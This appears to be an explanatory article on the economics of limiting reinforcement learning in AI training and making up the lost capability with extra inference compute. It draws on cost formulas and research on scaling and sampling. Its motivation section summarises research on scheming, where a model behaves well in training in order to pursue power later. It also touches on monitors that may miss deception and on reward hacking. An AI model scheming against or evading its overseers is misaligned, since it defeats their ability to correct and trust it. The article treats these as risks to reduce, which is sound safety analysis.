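# The economics of using inference compute instead of reinforcement learning

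## What would it mean to use inference compute instead of reinforcement learning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, get their ability from computing power used in both training and inference. Training shapes the model, and inference runs the finished model each time someone sends it a query. Within limits, developers can substitute one for the other, because a less thoroughly trained model may match a better trained one if it gets more computation per query.

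Some people who worry about the safety of advanced AI distrust reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. They would rather do little of it and make up for the lost ability by using more compute at inference. The common objection is that such a system would cost more to run than its rivals and answer more slowly.

### Training and inference

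A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Many repetitions of this produce a base model. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an essay on how training forms a model's character, describes pretraining as teaching the model to simulate many kinds of writer. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which narrows this range to a single helpful assistant.

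In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without text to imitate, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which answers people preferred. In outcome-based RL, it reflects whether the attempt worked, such as whether a program passed its tests. Nobody has to know the right method in advance, so this kind of training can teach a model things that no example showed it. RL has also become a large part of the cost of training. *Shaping the exploration* describes RL compute as similar to or greater than pretraining compute, and as enough for the assistant's character to drift in ways that are hard to predict.

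Inference compute is whatever the developer spends after all this, with the weights fixed. There are three main ways to spend more of it.

The model can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Every extra token requires another pass through the network. Longer reasoning is hard to separate from RL, since RL is a large part of how current models learned to reason well at length. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an essay centered on the reasoning model DeepSeek r1, estimates that 99.9% of that model's RL went into learning which mathematical strategies work best. A model without such training can still write at length, but the extra reasoning will probably improve its answers less.

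A second option is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a checker (a test suite, a proof checker or another model) picks the one that scores best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, ten samples give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, and it takes 22 to pass 90%. Best-of-n sampling achieves these success rates only if the checker always picks a correct answer when there is one, and for many kinds of work no such checker exists.

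Developers can also build a scaffold, an ordinary program that splits a task into parts, sends each part to the model as a separate call and feeds the results into later calls. One call might draft a plan, twenty might carry out its steps and another five might look for mistakes. More calls cost more money, and they also take longer unless they can run in parallel.

A low-RL design would use some mixture of the three. Its economics depend on the inference multiplier, k, which is how many times as much inference compute it needs per query to match an RL-trained model.

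### Why anyone would want less reinforcement learning

The fear behind low-RL designs is scheming, which means behaving well in training or under observation to pursue other goals later. In the book-length *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary methods (pretraining, then RLHF on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks) would produce a schemer, assuming the model is goal-directed, is somewhat better than humans, and understands its own situation.

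Carlsmith's worry starts from the fact that a score measures performance, not motive. Suppose two models do equally well on every task. One does the tasks because it has the goal its developers intended, while the other wants something unrelated, understands that it is in training, and performs well because it expects this to bring it power later. Their scores are the same, so training doesn't favor the first. And since a very wide range of goals would lead a model to behave like the second, while few goals fit the first description, training might easily produce a schemer like the second. But a schemer is at a disadvantage because it has to use some of its compute on scheming. In one toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that the extra reasoning takes ten steps out of 10,000, or 0.1% of the model's compute. He thinks this disadvantage outweighs the advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler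 goal, but he concedes that both could be too small to matter amid the noise of training.

The case for low-RL designs is that RL strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including a schemer's, so less RL should mean less selection for schemers.

Carlsmith does not draw that conclusion, and parts of his report count against it. He uses "reward" for any feedback signal that training applies to a model, so his argument also covers systems that never went through RL. He also leans towards wanting less "slack", the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward, because tight training gives developers more confidence about what they will end up with. (He guesses that pretraining leaves less slack than RL does, which could support low-RL designs.) His report better supports caution about long tasks. He thinks that training a model on goals that stretch over months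 makes it more likely to acquire the still longer-term goals that scheming requires, and he suggests shorter-horizon training as a fairly simple way to lower the risk. A low-RL design would therefore first cut outcome-based RL on long, open-ended work.

Carlsmith's report comes closest to describing an architecture when it discusses what short-horizon systems can do. Suppose a person wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about the approval its next suggestion will get could still help, provided the person can recognise a good next step when shown one. The person would reach the long-range goal through many short calls to the AI, with a competent check on each. Carlsmith considers this much safer than building an AI that has the long-range goal itself. He then lists reasons for continued pessimism, including the economic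 objection that such methods may not be "suitably competitive" with training long-horizon optimisers directly.

Alex Turner (2024) defended light training more openly in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calling it implausible that developers could keep scaling up networks, apply pretraining and "light RLHF", and end up with a schemer. He excluded systems deliberately trained to be agentic and autonomous. One commenter on the post agreed with the direction of his argument but put the probability nearer 5% than 0.1%, and defined RLHF as light if it steers the model without teaching it anything qualitatively new. One round of preference training on fewer than 100,000 examples would surely count. The commenter doubted whether the category was quite real, and whether it still included the training of GPT-4 or Claude 3, leading models of the time, since they had probably received so much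 outcome-based RL on coding.

That definition supports a second safety argument. If RLHF has taught the model nothing new, developers can train another copy of the pretrained model as a monitor, and it will be as competent as the system it watches. A critic in the thread replied that producing deceptive behaviour and detecting it are different skills, so equal knowledge doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch deception. That seems right, but an equally capable monitor is still better than one that is less capable than the system because RL has taught the system new skills.

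Another participant in the same discussion came closest to the low-RL idea, describing "imitation learning and no/less RL fine-tuning" as a safer setup. This person expected imitation to remain the most efficient source of new ability almost up to human level. If so, RL would have only a small gap left to fill, and a low-RL design would lose little capability. Developers have since used a lot of compute for RL, which seems at odds with that forecast.

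No one appears to have worked out a full proposal covering how much RL a developer may use, which inference methods would make up the difference, what they would cost and how much risk of scheming would remain. Several people find the general idea attractive, but critics of its economics have had to fill in the details themselves.

The premise that using less RL is safer is also disputed. *Thinking about reasoning models* argues that RL of the kind DeepSeek used adds little to what pretraining supplies and pushes models only weakly towards scheming, so there would be less to gain from cutting it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* explores an alternative that keeps RL for capabilities and tries to channel its worst side effect, models learning to earn reward in unintended ways, into a comparatively harmless motive. If something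 like that worked, developers could get the safety benefit without paying for extra inference compute.

### The alignment tax

Safety researchers call the downside of such choices an alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes the usual definition, which is the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (does what people want), compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned version, to so high that aligning the system makes it useless.

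Early studies measured the alignment tax as a drop in test scores. When OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data back in. Anthropic reported in 2022 that alignment training made its models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved its larger ones.

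In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, broadened the term "alignment tax" to cover three kinds. A performance tax is ability lost through alignment. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had since shrunk to about three.

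Leike proposed a measure for the first of these that applies directly to low-RL designs. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. If k is the inference multiplier, T = 100 × (k − 1). A system that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has k = 2, so its tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a system that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He puts its tax at 40%, but the formula gives 30% because it counts only the extra samples.

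Leike treated RL as the alignment method and the pretrained model as the untaxed baseline. In a low-RL design, the baseline is instead the RL-trained model, and the tax comes from limiting RL. The developer spends less on development because it skips most of an expensive training stage, and it may well release the model sooner. Nearly all of the tax falls on performance, and the developer incurs it with every query.

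There can still be an alignment tax even if some safety work makes models more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF made models safer and more useful at once, and that every leading laboratory adopted it for competitive reasons. One commenter on that essay replied that people use "alignment tax" to mean different things, and that safety work can make systems more useful on average while the easiest safe system is still harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. Another argued from opportunity cost that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to raise capability, the money it spends on alignment is still a tax, even if the work has useful side effects. Both points apply here. A little RLHF may be worth its cost, and a low-RL design can keep it. The dispute is over how far that design falls short of the best system that unrestricted RL could produce for the same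 money.

### The economic objection

The objection has four premises.

1. A developer pays for training once and for inference on every query. However expensive an RL run is, its cost per query shrinks as use grows, while a surcharge on inference never does.

2. Matching an RL-trained model takes a lot of extra inference. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size even if the base model received a lot of additional inference compute. In human evaluations, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even with worked examples in the larger model's prompt. This is weaker support than it looks, because much of the preference was for a model that tries to help at all, and light RLHF is enough to supply that.

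3. Users and rivals punish cost and delay. Leike judged that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily. He also noted that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though the products differed in other ways too.

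4. Developers will not bear the difference for the sake of safety. In Leike's account, firms in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. He makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, where the product does not have to win customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%, and depending on the numbers he could accept a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty.

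The conclusion that low-RL systems will lose to RL-trained ones depends on all four premises, and the second determines how strong the others must be. If k is 1.1, the objection holds only if the market is as unforgiving as Leike describes. If k is 100, the developer of a low-RL system would need very patient customers or a use where nobody competes on price.

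## When does a one-time training cost beat a cost paid on every query?

The objection's first premise is the ordinary accounting principle that a one-time cost can be amortised, or spread over everything it helps to produce. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes in passing that developers can raise inference spending only so far before a system costs too much to be useful, "while training compute can be amortized over usage". The amount of usage needed for training to be cheaper than extra inference depends on the cost of training, the cost of each query, and the inference multiplier k.

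### The break-even volume

Let R be the extra cost of RL and c the cost of answering one query with the RL-trained model. Over Q queries, the RL-trained model costs R + Qc. A low-RL design avoids R but needs k times as much inference, so it costs Qkc. (Both designs need pretraining, which cancels out.) The two totals are equal when R = Q(k − 1)c, so RL is the cheaper choice above a break-even volume of

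Q = R / ((k − 1)c)

Suppose RL costs $100 million and a query costs one cent. The $100 million is hypothetical but not extravagant. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is a little over $100 million a day. The table shows the break-even volume for several values of k, both for this use and for a second one in which each query costs a dollar.

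| k | Break-even at $0.01 a query | Time to reach it at a billion queries a day | Break-even at $1 a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50 billion queries | 50 days | 500 million queries |
| 2 | 10 billion | 10 days | 100 million |
| 5 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 days | 25 million |
| 100 | about 100 million | under 2.5 hours | about 1 million |

The gap keeps growing past the break-even point. At a billion one-cent queries a day, a low-RL design with k = 5 costs $40 million a day more to run than the alternative, or $14.6 billion over a year. Even with k = 1.2, it costs an extra $730 million a year to run and saves only $100 million in training. For a popular chatbot, the objection holds over a year of service for almost any k that isn't very close to 1.

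At a dollar a query, a specialist service that handles 10,000 queries a day would take almost seven years to reach the 25 million queries at which RL pays for itself. It would take that long because the service spends so little on inference in total. Multiplying both sides of the formula by c gives Qc = R/(k − 1), so RL pays for itself once total spending on inference with the RL-trained model passes R/(k − 1). With k = 5, that is $25 million, regardless of the cost per query.

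Besides chips, R should include the cost of writing tasks and graders for an RL run, minus what a low-RL developer would spend on building checkers and scaffolds.

### What an RL token costs in compute

Dollar figures for RL are mostly private, but anyone can estimate how much compute a token takes in an RL run compared with a token served to a user. *Learning-Zone Energy* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) sets out such an accounting for GRPO, a common RL method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. Generating a token takes about 2 operations for every parameter (weight) in the model, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another 2. Updating the weights takes 6, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. The total is 10 operations per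 parameter, compared with 2 for a token generated in ordinary use, so one RL token takes about as much compute as five inference tokens.

This gives the break-even point in tokens. An RL run that processes D tokens breaks even once the trained model has served 5D/(k − 1) tokens, which is D tokens when k = 6, 1.25D when k = 5, and 25D when k = 1.2.

In one run, Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition-style mathematics problems with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 2.4 billion tokens at 10 operations per parameter per token. If a low-RL version hypothetically needed k = 5 to match it, the run would have saved as much compute as it used after serving about 3 billion tokens, or three million answers of a thousand tokens each. Commercial runs are far larger, but the models they produce also serve far more traffic.

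The factor of five could be too high or too low. In the paper's experiments, a simple rule that takes almost no compute checks the final answer in place of the reward model, which reduces the count to 8 operations and the ratio to four. The proposed method saves more by updating the weights on only the 40% of problems the model currently learns most from, mainly those it solves about half the time. This reduces the original 10 operations to 6.4 and the ratio to 3.2. Such savings reduce R and bring the break-even point closer.

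The number of operations is also a poor guide to money, because chips work at very different efficiencies in training and inference. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) notes that training typically uses 40–60% of a chip's theoretical capacity, while inference can use as little as 1%, because a model produces its output one token at a time and the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. RL runs also generate text, so they are inefficient for the same reason. Suppose generation runs at 1% of capacity and everything else in the RL run at 50%. The 2 operations that generate a token then take as much chip time as 100 training operations. Adding the other 8 operations brings the RL token to 108 units of chip time, compared with 100 for the inference token. If generation reaches 10% of capacity, the figures are 18 and 10.

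An RL token may take anywhere from slightly more chip time than an inference token to about five times as much. Counting operations therefore probably overstates how much chip time RL takes relative to inference, which supports the objection. Best-of-n sampling may partly offset this, because drawing many answers to the same question at once gives the chip a larger batch and reduces its idle time.

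### The precedent in pretraining

Developers have already faced a version of this choice in pretraining. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. The laws imply that developers get the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter, increasing N and D in proportion as the budget grows. This ratio doesn't account for the cost of using the model after training.

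Sardana and colleagues added that cost. They hold quality fixed and look for the model that minimises

6ND + 2N·D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its working life. N appears in both terms, so a smaller model makes every later query cheaper. D appears only in the first, so a developer pays for longer training once. As expected use grows, the cheapest way to reach a given quality shifts towards a smaller model trained on more data.

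In their examples, a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens should instead train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, which saves 17% of total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. When use falls well short of the number of training tokens, the Chinchilla recipe is nearly optimal.

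Counting dollars instead of operations strengthens the result. Over 2 trillion tokens of inference, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one, because generating tokens uses hardware inefficiently.

Developers have also moved toward training small models on more data. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its first Llama model on 1 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. To test whether such long training still helps, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though at such high ratios extra data helped less than scaling laws fitted to ordinary training runs predict.

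This supports the objection, since developers who expect heavy use do pay more once in order to pay less per query. However, a developer who ignored the advice would have costs perhaps a fifth or a third higher than necessary, which is a serious disadvantage but far smaller than the fivefold surcharge in the first example. The extra upfront spending here also goes to pretraining, which a low-RL design can include too.

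Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, suggest that a system built around repeated sampling should use a much smaller model, trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They fix one budget for training and another for inference, then choose the model's size, its training data and the number of samples together. A smaller model gives weaker answers, but the same inference budget allows more of them. The compute for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model allows ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model or seventy by a 1-billion-parameter model. They based their recommendation on formulas fitted to 106 small models and eight tasks. Models they then trained this way did better than Chinchilla-style models with the same inference budget.

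A low-RL developer could therefore lower k by pretraining with repeated sampling in mind, instead of repeatedly sampling a model designed to answer once. This result is encouraging, but there is little evidence for it.

Every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. A problem counted as solved if any sample was correct, which assumes a perfect checker.

### Why the cheapest plan uses both

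The break-even formula covers only whether to buy a fixed amount of RL. Developers can also choose how much to buy, and the sensible amount depends on query volume.

Let T be the compute used for training, I the compute used per query, and Q the number of queries. Suppose the two kinds of compute substitute smoothly, so that ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the compute per query at the same quality. Then TI equals a constant, A, for a given quality. The developer wants to minimise total compute, T + QI, which equals T + QA/T because I = A/T. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives T² = QA, so total inference compute, QA/T, equals T. The developer therefore minimises total compute by using as much for training as for all queries combined.

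Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. The laboratory could use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20 without users noticing a difference.

High query volume favours training, but training should grow only with the square root of volume. If volume rises a hundredfold, it is best to use ten times as much training and a tenth as much inference per query.

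By the same algebra, doing m times less training than the optimum multiplies total cost by (m + 1/m)/2. Halving the training adds 25%, and cutting it tenfold makes the total about five times as high. If RL takes half of a developer's training compute, as *Shaping the exploration* estimates, dropping it would double the inference per query (k = 2) and raise total cost by 25%. That would be a bearable alignment tax, but the calculation assumes that a unit of RL compute does the same work as a unit of pretraining compute. If RL teaches skills that pretraining and sampling can supply only with far more compute, k will be much higher.

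The exchange rate between training and inference can also differ from one for one. If ten times as much training cuts inference by a factor of 10ᵃ, the best plan spends a times as much on training as on inference. With a = 2, a budget of 300 units should put 200 into training and 100 into inference. Epoch AI notes that a would have to be below 0.1 or above 10 for the best plan to spend over ten times as much on one as on the other, and it finds no evidence for values that extreme.

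The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. On that estimate, *a* is about one half, so a third of the money should go on RL and two thirds on inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that Ord read the slopes off a few points on an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and that RL methods have probably improved since. But it agrees with Ord that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which means an RL-trained model also has a substantial inference bill.

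Smooth substitution also has limits. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how far several techniques could stretch it. They counted only the range over which one kind of compute replaces the other at a marginal rate better than 6 to 1. Their results, converted from orders of magnitude (powers of ten) to ordinary factors, were roughly these:

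| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Searching through possible moves in the board game Hex | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing the least important weights) | 10× | 10× |
| Repeated sampling with an expensive check | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling with a cheap check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

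They concluded that a typical technique cuts one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than ten. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, with the gain limited because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. The last row is the major exception, and it applies where a machine can check answers cheaply and failed attempts do no harm. They had seen it only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs.

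For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could train with a tenth of the compute by using 10 to 100 times more on each query. With k = 10, the one-cent chatbot in the first example breaks even after about 1.1 billion queries, which takes little more than a day. Their estimate is for training in general, and the multiplier for RL alone may be quite different.

The Hex row comes closest to measuring RL. The programs were versions of AlphaZero, which learns by RL from games against itself and also searches ahead while it plays. The exchange rate between training and search depends on how good the system already is. At low levels of play, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 40 times more search. Among strong players, 40 times more training compute reduced the search needed by only a factor of 13. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other, because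 a larger network could not reach that level without more search. These results may not carry over to office work, since Hex is a board game with fixed rules.

Finally, the derivation assumes, as do Sardana and colleagues, that the developer knows Q in advance, but developers have to choose T before they know whether anyone will want the product. If the product fails, a developer that relied on RL has still paid R, while one that used little RL and more inference stops paying when the queries stop. Uncertain demand is therefore a reason to lean towards inference, at least for a new product or a small company.

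### Increasing returns

Another argument strengthens the objection for the largest developers. Epoch AI applied the same trade-off to how much an AI system can produce, rather than to what a fixed amount of work costs.

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that, with training fixed, doubling inference compute runs twice as many copies of the model and so doubles output. The second is that, as before, a developer can trade a factor of x in training for a factor of xᵃ in inference without changing the output. Together they imply that output is proportional to I·Tᵃ, where T is training compute and I is now total inference compute. With a = 1, doubling only inference doubles output, while doubling both training and inference quadruples it, because the developer runs twice as many copies and each is twice as productive.

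If a rival doubles both training and inference three times, its output rises 64-fold. A developer that doubled inference three times but kept training fixed would increase its output only eightfold. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of a low-RL design, which can still spend more on pretraining. But it shows that a cap on RL could put a developer further behind as the industry grows, even if the gap is small at first.

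Such returns can't continue forever, because producing a token must take some minimum amount of computation, and for any given task there is presumably a level of training beyond which more doesn't usefully help. Epoch AI also leaves out falling prices, which would reduce the value of the extra output. The argument still holds if the trade-off works only while training and inference stay within some range of each other, since a growing developer can expand both together.

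### Short-lived models

A developer can spread training costs over many queries only if the model stays in use long enough, and newer models now overtake the leading one quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

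At a billion one-cent queries a day, inference for the RL-trained model costs $490 million over seven weeks, so a $100 million RL run pays for itself if k is above about 1.2. If the run costs $1 billion, k has to be above 3. For a smaller developer with 10 million queries a day and a $100 million run, the threshold is about 21. A short model lifetime therefore matters a good deal to small developers, but it matters to large ones only if RL is very expensive or k is small.

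Seven weeks is also a pessimistic estimate of a model's working life, because a model doesn't lose its customers the day it loses first place. The intervals between a developer's own releases are a better guide. According to the table behind Epoch AI's finding, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of May 2026, at intervals of six to sixteen weeks. Some customers stay with an old version after a new one is released. The tasks and graders written for one RL run can probably also be used in the next, so part of what R paid for remains useful after the model is replaced.

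### Rare and valuable problems

A low-RL design looks most economical when queries are few, each is worth a lot, and a machine can check the answers. Research mathematics fits these conditions about as well as any real use. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 problems selected from 652 that were still open on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, gives each model one attempt per problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems (3%).

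At $300 a problem, the whole test costs at most $20,400 per model. If RL cost $100 million and served no other purpose, a low-RL design with k = 5 would be cheaper for up to about 83,000 such problems. Even with k = 500, it would be cheaper to run on all 652 open problems on the website. A mathematician who wants a particular conjecture settled might well pay $1,500 instead of $300.

The benchmark, however, fixes a budget and doesn't measure k, so its results don't show whether a low-RL design would solve these problems at any price. RL also usually serves other purposes. A developer that has already put a general-purpose model through RL for its paying customers can use it for mathematics at no further training cost. R is then zero, and the low-RL design costs more at any k above 1. Low volume favors a low-RL system only if its developer doesn't need RL elsewhere, or if the choice is whether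 to add a further round of RL for that one field.

### Internal research

Developers' own research once looked like another low-volume use. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to offer cheap-to-run models to the public and keep more capable versions, which use more inference compute, for themselves or a few customers, perhaps to speed up their own AI research. Leike's exception for alignment research relies on a similar idea.

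That reasoning weakens once AI agents do a laboratory's everyday work. An agent that writes code or runs experiments can call a model thousands of times a day without anyone typing a query. If a laboratory keeps 30,000 agents running at once and each uses a dollar's worth of inference an hour, the bill is $720,000 a day. With R at $100 million and k = 5, RL pays for itself once total inference spending reaches $25 million, which takes 35 days. At ten dollars an hour per agent, it takes three and a half days.

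If chips are scarce, the laboratory may also be unable to buy the extra inference compute that a low-RL design needs, and would have to take it from other work. With k = 5, hardware that could run 30,000 RL-trained agents would run only 6,000 low-RL agents of the same quality, so the laboratory would get less research done. A small team working on alignment could accept that more easily than a company whose agents do most of its engineering.

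## How much extra inference does it take to match a model trained with reinforcement learning?

The break-even formula requires a value for the inference multiplier k, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it for a leading commercial system. Measuring it would require the RL-trained model, the model it started from, and a serious effort to get the best performance out of the latter. Estimates therefore rely on some probability theory and a set of experiments on small open models, mostly in mathematics. In those experiments, k was between about 2 and 16 with a perfect checker. Without one, the low-RL system often failed to catch up with any amount of inference compute tested.

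### Repeated attempts

The simplest substitute for RL is to let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer, reaching a success rate of q takes

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, which is the earlier best-of-n formula rearranged. Suppose RL would raise the success rate to 50%. A base model that succeeds 5% of the time gets there in 14 attempts, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 693.

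| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts to reach 50% | Attempts to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

For small p, reaching a 50% target takes about k = 0.7/p attempts, so k depends mainly on how often the base model already succeeds. Stopping at the first correct answer reduces the average number of attempts. At p = 5%, it lowers the average from 14 to about 10.

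These figures assume that every problem is equally hard, which overstates the benefit of repeated sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 answers to each of 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and a version they had trained with GRPO. The base model solved 10.3% of the problems on a single attempt. If it had the same chance on every problem, it would have solved 82% of them within 16 attempts. It actually solved 31%, because it solves some problems often and many others almost never.

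| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | RL-trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Four attempts by the base model match one by the RL-trained model. The base model's answers are about half as long (3,248 tokens on average, versus 6,504), so four of them use about twice as many tokens as one from the RL-trained model. On this test k is therefore about 2, not counting the compute needed to check the answers. The gap in performance narrows as both models get more attempts and is gone at 256, so RL saves the least for developers who already plan to sample many answers to each problem.

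*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula to the same pattern. To match N attempts by the RL-trained model, the base model needs about αN^β attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME, with β set at 0.6, α ranged from 2.3 to 7.0 across seven models, so one RL attempt is worth about two to seven base attempts. For a model with α = 2.64, sixteen RL attempts are worth only about fourteen base attempts.

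That comparison favours the base model, because Sun and colleagues let it use its best sampling settings. They also compared the base and trained versions of one model under 24 settings, using the same settings for both. When each version had one, two or four attempts per problem, the base model never caught up. With eight attempts each, it caught up under two of the settings, and with 16 attempts each, it caught up under 13 settings. Both studies count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a perfect checker.

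### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 97% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time. If RL produces that improvement, a base model that can only retry the whole task needs 68 runs to match the RL-trained model, or about 47 on average if it stops at the first success.

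If a checker can judge each step as it happens, the base model only has to raise its success rate on single steps from 80% to 97%. Two tries give 96% and three give 99.2%. Most steps succeed on the first try, so a system that allows up to three averages only 1.24 tries per step. That puts k at about 1.2 before counting the compute used for checking, or about 2.5 if checking a step takes as much compute as doing it.

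The same difference in skill can therefore multiply the inference needed by 47 or by 1.2, depending on where the checks are. In Carlsmith's example, a person approves an AI's suggestions one at a time, so each step is checked. This would take far less inference than launching whole plans and seeing which ones succeed.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n also has a theoretical limit. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a new system's outputs have moved from the base model's. They sample answers from the new system, subtract each answer's log probability under the base model from its log probability under the new system, and average the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A shift of 10 nats means the new system's answers are typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the base model.

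According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), best-of-n can move a model by at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats. Four samples allow 0.6 nats, sixteen allow 1.8, and a thousand allow 5.9. A shift of 10 nats takes about 59,900 samples, and every further nat multiplies the cost by about 2.7. RL doesn't face this limit, because small changes to each token add up over a long answer. An average shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

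Matching such a model may take fewer than 59,900 samples, because RL may move a model further than the task requires. If a base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a system that always answers correctly can be as little as ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the base model. The distance is smallest when the system drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Getting to 50% takes only 0.8 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that levels off at the same point. If the best answer already has a 5% probability, sampling can't move the system more than about 3 nats from the base model, however many samples are drawn.

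Habits of style can account for much of the rest. The RL-trained model in Zhang and colleagues' study consistently opened its answers with "Alright". If the base model did so one time in a thousand, this habit alone would add almost 7 nats unrelated to mathematical ability. The bound therefore gives a value for k only when the task itself needs the shift.

### Power sampling

A perfect checker is hard to get, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a way to use extra inference compute without any checker. It starts from the idea that RL mostly sharpens a model, meaning that it raises the probability of answers that were already likely under the base model. If that is all RL does, a developer could skip it and sample from a sharpened version of the base model instead.

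Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer x. Power sampling aims to draw answers in proportion to p(x)^α. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4. With that value, an answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes sixteen times as likely.

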